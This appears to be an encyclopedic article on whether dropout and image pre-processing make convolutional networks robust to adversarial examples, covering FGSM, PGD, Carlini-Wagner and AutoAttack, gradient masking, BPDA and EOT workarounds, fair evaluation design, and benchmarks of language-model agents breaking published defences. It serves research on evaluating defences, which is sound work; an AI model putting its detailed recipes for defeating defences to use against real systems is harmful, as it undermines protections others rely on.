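# Dropout and image pre-processing as factors in the adversarial robustness of convolutional networks

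## What are dropout, image pre-processing and adversarial robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A standard design is the convolutional neural network, whose layers slide small grids of learned weights across the image to detect local patterns. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger parts of objects. The final layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

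Adversarial robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when somebody deliberately alters the image to make it fail. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units inside the network. Image pre-processing is every operation applied to the image before the first learned layer. Researchers introduced dropout to stop networks from memorising their training data, and pre-processing exists mainly to bring images to the size and range of values that a network accepts. Researchers have since proposed both as defences against adversarial changes.

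### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a wider definition that includes any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small. The narrow definition is practical because the original label still holds if the change is small enough, so nobody has to relabel the attacked picture.

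Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put the narrow sense formally. Take an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. A second image z is adversarial if the classifier's top class for z is not c, if z is a valid image, and if the distance between x and z is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. It means nothing until one names the distance, and two distances dominate the literature. With δ = z − x for the perturbation, they are

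‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make a few large ones or many tiny ones.

The measured size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale as well as the norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale from 0 to 1, where black to white is a change of 1. Other papers use the raw 8-bit scale from 0 to 255. The most common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, is therefore 8 on the 8-bit scale and 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. Budgets in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 are also not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, and shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

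Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack within the budget. It is measured against a particular attack and is an upper bound because, as Goodfellow points out, a smarter attack could lower it. Some papers instead give the attack success rate, the share of attacked images to which the model assigns the wrong label the attacker wants. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model or build adversarial examples on another model, which often transfer to the target.

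### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the oldest attack still in wide use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) from an observation about linear models. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of input values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with weights averaging 0.01 in size, a shift of 0.007 per value moves the sum by about 10.5.

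A deep network is not linear, but over short distances it may be close to it. FGSM treats it as linear and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which training is meant to minimize, θ is the weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 0.1, measured after pre-processing had rescaled the pixels.

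Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. It then recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a loss surface that bends.

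The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, rather than maximising the loss within a fixed budget. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f falls to zero once the logit of the chosen class exceeds all the others, and a binary search sets the constant c. Using logits matters because softmax probabilities flatten out when a network is confident and leave almost no gradient to follow. In one extreme case that Carlini and Wagner report on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel fooled a network called Inception v3.

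Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

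### Why a one-step attack is weak evidence

FGSM calculates the slope of the loss at one point, x, and treats it as constant across the whole budget. When the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within that budget, or the slope at x may have pointed the wrong way, and the result alone doesn't show which. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, and their figures show how much the choice of attack can matter even for a genuine defence.

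| Attack on the same model | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | RobustBench |

The first and last attacks differ by twelve points on this model, which has real resistance, but the gap can be far wider. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on FGSM examples and tested it after every epoch (a full pass through the training images). Within a single epoch, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, yet it still resisted FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network appear robust.

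Pan also followed the collapse at finer intervals. Before it, the one-step attack and PGD largely agreed in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Afterwards the similarity was 0.00, so the single step no longer indicated where the adversarial examples lay. Three-step PGD was also too weak a test, measuring 86% robust accuracy on a network that ten-step PGD defeated. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

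### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training replaces ordinary training images with adversarial examples so that the network learns to label them correctly. An attack, usually PGD, keeps generating new examples against the network's current weights. Adversarial training has held up better under strong attack than other practical defences, so it is the standard for judging dropout and pre-processing.

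RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists the best current results on CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, its top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 94.78% and 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, which affects the order. The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack fitted to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

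The top model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). They trained on 300 million synthetic images and ran a ten-step attack on every batch, so each training iteration took about nine times as much computation as a normal one. They estimate that robust accuracy at this perturbation budget levels off near 90% however much computing power is added. People do no better on the attacked images, because some perturbations change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits.

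Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points at this budget. Dropout and pre-processing are appealing partly because their drawbacks are so small by comparison. Even if they improve robustness much less than adversarial training does, the gain could be worthwhile, provided it is real.

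### Dropout

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but badly on new ones. They omitted a random half of the feature detectors on each training case, so that no detector could rely on particular others being present.

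In the form that current software uses, each unit's output hᵢ is multiplied by a random on-off value and rescaled:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢ hᵢ / (1 − p),  where mᵢ = 1 with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise

The dropout rate p is the probability that a unit's output is set to zero, and mᵢ is a Bernoulli variable, or biased coin flip. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output unchanged. At p = 0.5, for example, a unit with output 3 becomes either 0 or 6, and the mean is still 3. Each training case gets a new mask, so training uses a vast number of thinned networks that share one set of weights.

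Training-time dropout, the usual practice, masks units only during training. The trained network uses all its units and always gives the same output for the same image, so any protection against attacks has to come from dropout's effect on the weights.

Test-time dropout leaves the masks on during prediction, so the same photograph can receive different labels on different runs. The operator may average many runs to steady the answer. The randomness might hinder an attacker, because the attacker's gradient is computed with one mask and the next prediction uses another. Test-time dropout therefore needs to be tested separately from dropout used only in training. RobustBench cannot be used to test it, because the entry rules in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, admit only models with no randomness in the forward pass, on the ground that random defences often make gradient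 attacks harder without improving robustness much.

Architectures differ in where they apply dropout. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and the later VGG networks apply it at a rate of 0.5 in their large fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Standard residual networks (ResNets) don't use dropout, but some wider variants do. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) trained one with a dropout rate of 0.3 in its convolutional layers.

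Dropout tends to be less effective in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. DeVries and Taylor give two reasons. Convolutional layers have far fewer weights, so they need less regularisation, and neighbouring positions in an image carry much the same information, so neighbouring units still pass on much of what a dropped unit would have. A result from AlexNet may therefore not carry over to a ResNet with dropout added for an experiment.

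### Image pre-processing

A typical ImageNet pipeline handles a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel JPEG photograph of a dog as follows.

1. Decoding turns the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255.
2. Resizing brings the shorter side to 256 pixels, which gives 341×256. Each new pixel now stands for roughly 137 old ones.
3. A centre crop keeps the middle 224×224 pixels and throws away over two fifths of the resized picture.
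4. Division by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1.
5. Normalisation subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, both computed beforehand over the training set. For red on ImageNet these are 0.485 and 0.229, so a raw red value of 200 becomes 0.784 and then about 1.31.

Pre-processing differs between networks. Inception v3 takes 299×299 images, while CIFAR-10 images are small enough to need no resizing. Normalisation rescales any perturbation along with the image, so the same perturbation budget has a different value before and after step 5.

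How much pre-processing a perturbation must survive depends on where the attacker adds it. If the attacker uploads an altered photograph, the perturbation has to survive all five steps. In most academic experiments, the attacker alters the 224×224 image after the crop, so only the last two steps remain, and neither removes any of the perturbation. Pre-processing defences add further operations at this point, such as another round of JPEG compression, a blur, or a resize by a random amount.

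### Two claims to test

Training-time dropout may improve adversarial robustness by spreading a network's reliance over many features. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes how dropout pushes each unit towards a feature that helps regardless of which other units are present. If a decision rests on a hundred such features instead of three, an attacker should have to disturb more of them to change it. This can be tested by comparing two networks that differ only in their dropout rate. If the argument is right, the one with dropout will keep higher robust accuracy under a strong white-box attack at the same budget.

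Simple arithmetic suggests that whether spreading weight across features improves robustness could depend on the norm. Suppose a unit adds up n equally informative features with positive weights that sum to 1. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can shift the total by ε times the ℓ2 length of the weight vector, which is ε if one feature carries all the weight and ε/√n if all share it equally. With a hundred features, equal sharing reduces the shift to a tenth. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the total by ε in both cases, since it can change every feature by ε at once. This calculation is only a guide, because features deep inside a network are not pixels, but it gives a reason to doubt that spreading alone would help under the ℓ∞ budgets that most experiments use.

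The claim for image pre-processing is that an operation T removes part of the perturbation δ from an adversarial image x + δ and leaves enough of the picture to classify. If so, T(x + δ) should be closer to T(x) than x + δ is to x, the network should recover the correct label, and accuracy on clean images should barely drop. One can test this with an unaware attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples without knowing about T. Goodfellow considers this the easy case for the defender, who moves second and can choose an operation that suits perturbations that already exist. The hard case is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows T and searches for a δ that survives it.

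## How can a network look robust when it is not?

Testing a network with a weak attack overstates its robust accuracy. Even with a strong attack, a comparison can mislead, because two networks that differ in dropout or pre-processing usually differ in other ways too. Researchers need to rule out both errors before crediting a gain to dropout or pre-processing.

### Three kinds of gradient masking

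In Pan's experiment, the gradients became useless by accident during training. The design of a defence can also mask gradients, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of such masking.

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is wrong. Rounding pixel values shatters the gradient, as does the rounding step in JPEG compression. Numerical error can too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a defence that computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients unstable when run on a computer. Removing this computation was enough to break the defence.

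A stochastic gradient changes from one run to the next because the network or its pre-processing draws random numbers, as test-time dropout does.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in very long computations. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, multiplies the slopes of successive steps. Thirty steps with a slope of 0.5 give a product of about 10⁻⁹, and thirty with a slope of 2 give about 10⁹. Pre-processing that runs a neural network many times creates such long computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative network to shift each image towards a more probable one before classification.

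| Component | Masking it can cause | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time dropout | None by design | Ordinary PGD |
| Test-time dropout | Stochastic | Averages gradients over masks |
| Normalisation | None by design | Ordinary PGD |
| Rounding, JPEG compression | Shattered | Uses a differentiable stand-in |
| Random resizing or padding | Stochastic | Averages gradients over draws |
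| Random pixel removal, then reconstruction | Shattered and stochastic | Does both |
| Repeated use of a generative network | Vanishing or exploding | Uses a stand-in or changes variables |

Training-time dropout leaves an ordinary gradient, so it should be the easiest of these to test, but the network's confidence can complicate the test. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a network is confident and can be as large as 1 when two classes are nearly tied. Tramèr and colleagues examined an attack that omitted PGD's sign operation and so depended on the gradient's size. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with a loss based on logits. If dropout changes a network's confidence, researchers using a careless attack could mistake that for a change in robustness.

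### Getting a direction out of a staircase

Take an image that consists of a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1, and suppose its true label is "dark". A pre-processing step g rounds the value to the nearest tenth. The classifier then computes s, the lead of "light" over "dark", and answers "light" if s is positive:

g(x) = round(10x) / 10  and  s(z) = 4(z − 0.55), where z = g(x)

Suppose the pixel is 0.53 and the budget is 0.031. The pixel rounds to 0.5, so s is −0.2 and the answer is correctly "dark". Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 also rounds to 0.5, so the output's gradient is zero across this range. FGSM moves the pixel by 0.031 times the sign of the gradient, so the pixel does not change and the experimenter records a failed attack. But raising the pixel to 0.561 is within the budget, and would change the answer to "light", because 0.561 rounds to 0.6 and makes s +0.2.

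Athalye and colleagues' remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real operation forwards and, when computing the gradient, replaces it with something similar that has a usable slope. Pre-processing is meant to leave the picture looking much the same, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

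In the example, the forward pass gives z = 0.5. The slope of s there is 4, and multiplying by the stand-in's slope of 1 leaves 4. This is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by 0.031 to 0.561, which rounds to 0.6, and the classifier gets it wrong. Rounding has enlarged the perturbation from 0.031 to 0.1. For a pixel at 0.50, rounding instead removes any perturbation within the budget. Rounding could therefore help or hurt on balance, and we can't tell which from an attack whose gradients are all zero.

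On a full image, the approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The stand-in function must also be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass as well, the attack became much weaker or failed completely because it was targeting a different model.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding's inventors designed an attack for it that left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA, which replaced the abrupt steps between 0 and 1 with smooth ramps, left 0%. When the inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined model had trained against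 the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

BPDA has limits. Tramèr and colleagues warn that it suits operations that are almost differentiable, and they needed a different method for the k-winners-take-all defence. This defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch units on and off, and each gradient is valid only in a minute region around the point where the attacker computes it. They therefore averaged gradients from 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from the originally reported 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

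An attacker can also estimate the slope without gradients by comparing outputs at points some distance apart. On the staircase, s is −0.2 at 0.48 and +0.2 at 0.58. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 4, the same slope that BPDA gives.

### Averaging over random draws

For random defences, the standard tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let r stand for the random draw, such as a dropout mask or a resize factor, and f_r for the model with that draw. EOT uses the identity

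∇ₓ 𝔼ᵣ[f_r(x)] = 𝔼ᵣ[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate the gradient of the model's average behaviour by drawing n masks, computing a gradient for each and averaging them. The attacker needs to know how the masks are sampled, but not which mask will be used next.

A small example shows why a single draw of the dropout mask is not enough. Suppose a score depends on one pixel through two units with slopes 3 and −2, so its slope without dropout is 1. Test-time dropout at a rate of 0.5 keeps each unit half the time and doubles the output of any unit it keeps. The four equally likely masks give slopes of 2 with both units on, 6 with only the first, −4 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The slope from a single draw therefore has the wrong sign a quarter of the time and is zero another quarter, even though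 the four slopes average to 1.

The average of ten draws in this example still has a standard error of about 1.1, which is larger than the slope. An iterative attack can still succeed because it draws new masks at every step, so the errors partly cancel across steps. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a weighted form of test-time dropout. They also used EOT against random resizing and BPDA against fixed transformations such as JPEG compression.

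EOT multiplies the computation an attack needs by n. This does not in itself protect the network, and Athalye and colleagues reject evaluations that cap the attacker's computing power. Two defences that fail equally often are equally robust, even if one takes ten seconds to break and the other takes one.

Attackers need a different method when the pre-processing is a long chain of computation. If the pre-processing g maps every image onto some restricted set, the attacker can look for a differentiable function h whose outputs already lie in that set, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels, and the gradient no longer has to pass through g. BPDA sometimes works too. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinarily trained classifier, and BPDA reduced this to 9%.

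### Five warning signs

Masking is often unintended, and the people who build a defence may not notice it. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make them suspect it.

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, the inventors' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but examples borrowed from another model left only 67%.
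3. An attack without a budget fails to reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the picture with one of a different class. Even a budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale is enough to turn every image into the same grey square.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. A useful gradient should beat guessing. On the staircase, a random point within the budget fools the classifier about 18% of the time, and FGSM never does. For real images, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more.
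5. A larger budget does not bring more success. Every perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one.

These signs are informative only if the attack is sound. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tried to make undefended ImageNet networks predict a chosen wrong label using FGSM. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, and even less often when ε was raised. This matched the fifth sign, but the cause was the use of a one-step attack on a hard target, since ten iterations achieved very good success rates on every model.

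The absence of all five signs on Athalye and colleagues' list does not prove that a defence works. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign, a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones. Pan's network, which resisted FGSM but not PGD, would show this sign but not the first one on the list.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attack, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

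Of the seven defences that depended on masking, only Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. It replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with the closest match that a generative network can produce. The attack on it succeeded on 45% of images. By the definitions used here, five of the seven were forms of pre-processing, one was a form of test-time dropout, and one was a method for detecting adversarial examples. The two defences that did not depend on masking were both versions of adversarial training.

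### Why published networks are poor comparisons

Suppose that someone avoids masking, attacks VGG, Inception and ResNet with a strong white-box method, and finds that VGG is the hardest to fool. VGG also has heavy dropout, but the experiment cannot show that dropout is the cause. The comparison is confounded because several possible causes vary together, and the experiment cannot separate them.

Su and colleagues' study is a good example because of its size. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, starting from the same 1,000 images and leaving out those that a network already misclassified. For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. More accurate networks tended to need smaller perturbations. The six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness fell close to the line

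ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

By this formula, halving the error rate lowers the required perturbation by about 0.02. The table shows four of the six networks and the distortion calculated from the line for each. Batch normalisation, in the last column, rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch of images.

| Network | Year | Accuracy | Distortion on the fitted line | Large fully connected layers with dropout | Batch normalisation |
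|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.9% | 0.038 | Yes | No |
| VGG 16 | 2014 | 71.5% | 0.026 | Yes | No |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 2016 | 77.8% | 0.018 | No | Yes |
| NASNet | 2017 | 82.7% | 0.011 | No | Yes |

In the table, attackers need roughly twice the perturbation to fool networks with dropout, but dropout may not be the cause. Batch normalisation could explain the difference equally well, by making the networks that use it less robust. Lower accuracy or the simpler layout of the older networks might also explain it. Adding more published models wouldn't help much to separate these explanations, because designers tend to adopt and drop these features together.

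Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size, since networks from one family have similar robustness whatever their depth. That is a fair reading of their results, but "architecture" here includes more than layout. Members of a family often also share a dropout policy, a normalisation method and a pre-processing recipe. Some differ in input size. The three MobileNets in the study take images 128, 160 and 224 pixels wide, and the networks for larger images also have more channels in each layer.

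Input size affects the measurement as well as the network. Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distortion by the number of pixels to make the networks comparable, but this overcorrects. If an attacker changes n values by the same amount e, the ℓ2 length is e√n, and dividing by n leaves e/√n. A network that takes 299-pixel images would therefore score about a quarter lower than one that takes 224-pixel images, even if the same change per pixel fooled both.

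The range of a network's logits can also make it look robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack has an optional setting that requires the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a given margin. At a margin of 40, the attack almost never succeeded against a small MobileNet, even though this network was among the most vulnerable when measured by the size of the perturbation needed. Logit ranges differ between networks, so a margin that is easy to reach on one may be nearly unreachable on another.

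Black-box comparisons depend on which network the adversarial examples were built on. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of networks and found that iterative FGSM examples transferred between ResNets of different depths nearly 100% of the time, but often transferred much less well to other families. Examples built on a ResNet would therefore make other ResNets look weak.

### What a fair test looks like

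Researchers can avoid confounding by training networks specifically for the comparison. To test dropout, they would train a single architecture with rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, keeping the data, training schedule and pre-processing the same. To test dropout and JPEG compression together, they would need four versions: one with neither, one with only dropout, one with only compression, and one with both. If they compared only the versions with neither and both, they could not tell which of the two had made the difference.

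Two networks trained with identical settings can differ in robust accuracy by chance, because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the images. Each version therefore needs several training runs with different seeds, to show whether an effect is larger than this variation. At a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling the test images adds a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with CIFAR-10's full 10,000.

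Experimenters should set the perturbation budget in raw pixels, before any pre-processing. Suppose one experimenter allows a change of 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale and another applies the same number after ImageNet normalisation, which divides red values by 0.229. The second attacker can change a raw red value by only 0.007, which is less than 2 on the 8-bit scale instead of about 8. The second network would look far more robust only because of the units. For the same reason, resizing should be part of the model under attack, so that the attacker alters the original picture and the perturbation is resized with it.

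The attacker should also know how the defence works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even when everyone knows its design. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. Random masks drawn afresh for each prediction meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because an attacker could work it out by subtraction. They see very little value in testing with attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, and call such tests a bare minimum.

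Running several attacks guards against the weakness of any one, as long as the experimenter combines the results image by image. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is zero, but either attack's overall score would give 50%. Experimenters should also report clean accuracy, because a network that becomes worse at classifying ordinary images may also become harder to fool, as AlexNet's place in Su and colleagues' results suggests.

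### When adaptive attacks are too weak

The adaptive attack is the hardest part of this design to get right. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this change had led to better defences, they examined 13 recent ones, 12 for images and one for speech, and circumvented them all using only techniques that were already well known.

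The original evaluation of ME-Net was careful but still fell short. This defence removes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, so its gradients are shattered and stochastic. The evaluation used BPDA for the reconstruction and restarted the attack many times, but it did not average over the random removals at each step. Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the BPDA attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and then added EOT with 40 draws per step.

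| Attack | ME-Net, ordinary training | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| PGD with BPDA and EOT | 15% | 32% |

The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it worse.

Tramèr and colleagues then removed the pre-processing and attacked the bare classifier, expecting its accuracy to collapse. They could not get it below 10%, although the network had never trained on adversarial examples. The remaining robustness seems to come from the weights, which the network had learned from images with random pixels missing. Such training is close to applying dropout to the input, so the result gives some support to the idea that random removal can teach a network slightly more robust features. They leave open whether a better attack would eliminate this remaining accuracy.

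Another defence, Mixup Inference, blends each image with a random selection of others and averages the network's outputs. In the original evaluation, the network had about 57% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% without the blending. That attack generated several adversarial examples, each from noisy gradients, and then averaged the examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9% and removed almost all of the apparent gain.

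They also noticed that the original adaptive attack had done little better than one designed without knowledge of the defence. Knowing the defence ought to help an attacker a lot, so a small difference suggests that the attack does not use that knowledge.

A network can also look robust because the attack optimises the wrong objective, even when the gradients are fine. One defence used a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class did not accept it. The original attack tried to fool the detectors of all the wrong classes at once, although it only needed to fool the one for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, optimising only for that class and its detector. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, this reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

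Their general advice is to keep attacks simple and to add a complication only when plain gradient descent fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose. They advise against copying an attack from an earlier paper, because for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is not robust. Fixed suites of attacks have the same weakness. AutoAttack had covered four of the same 13 defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that tailored attacks broke completely. They concluded that no automated tool could replace tailored attacks.

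### Attacks by language-model agents

Unlike a fixed suite of attacks, an AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents do this. The targets include real defences, in the form of research code from papers, and "homework exercise" defences, which are real methods rewritten to be easy to analyse. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

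Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an earlier version of the benchmark. They started with more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these to 51 working implementations of published defences, and added 24 exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half of the clean accuracy. The agent follows the same steps as a person would. It runs the model, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and then extends that to an iterative attack.

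The best agent on real code in that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and the iterative attack on 11. Many of the failures were ordinary software problems, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. Others came from gradient masking. In one case, an agent handled a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient, the sum of the input pixels. When the gradients existed but did not help the attack, the agents never found the fix.

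The defences that survived are not necessarily robust, because an agent that could not run a defence's code never tested the idea behind it. A successful attack does not always show that the idea is flawed either, because some implementations are simplified or badly tuned.

The published scores stop at models from 2025, and the project's public log of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37% probably understates what current agents could do. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore seems weaker than it did in 2020.

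## Does training with dropout make a network harder to fool?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014, in the paper that introduced FGSM, that dropout does not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and neither do pretraining or averaging over several models. They attributed the vulnerability to networks behaving too much like linear models. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training images too closely. Dropout is one of the most common forms of regularisation, so if that conjecture were right, it should make networks harder to fool.

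### The first networks to fail had dropout

Their main test case was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They trained it with dropout on MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified fewer than 1% of the clean test digits. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, it misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Changing pixels by a quarter of their range would be a very large change to a photograph, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

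Goodfellow and colleagues also tried several alternatives.

| Network | Error on FGSM examples, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Maxout network with dropout | 89.4% |
| Maxout network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% |
| Maxout network with FGSM adversarial training | 17.9% |

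Training on random noise hardly helps because the noise rarely points in a harmful direction. If a unit sums 784 pixels with weights of equal size m, an attacker who changes each pixel by ε to match the sign of its weight shifts the sum by 784εm. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by only about √784 εm, or 28εm. The disturbances the network sees in training are therefore about 28 times weaker than the attacker's.

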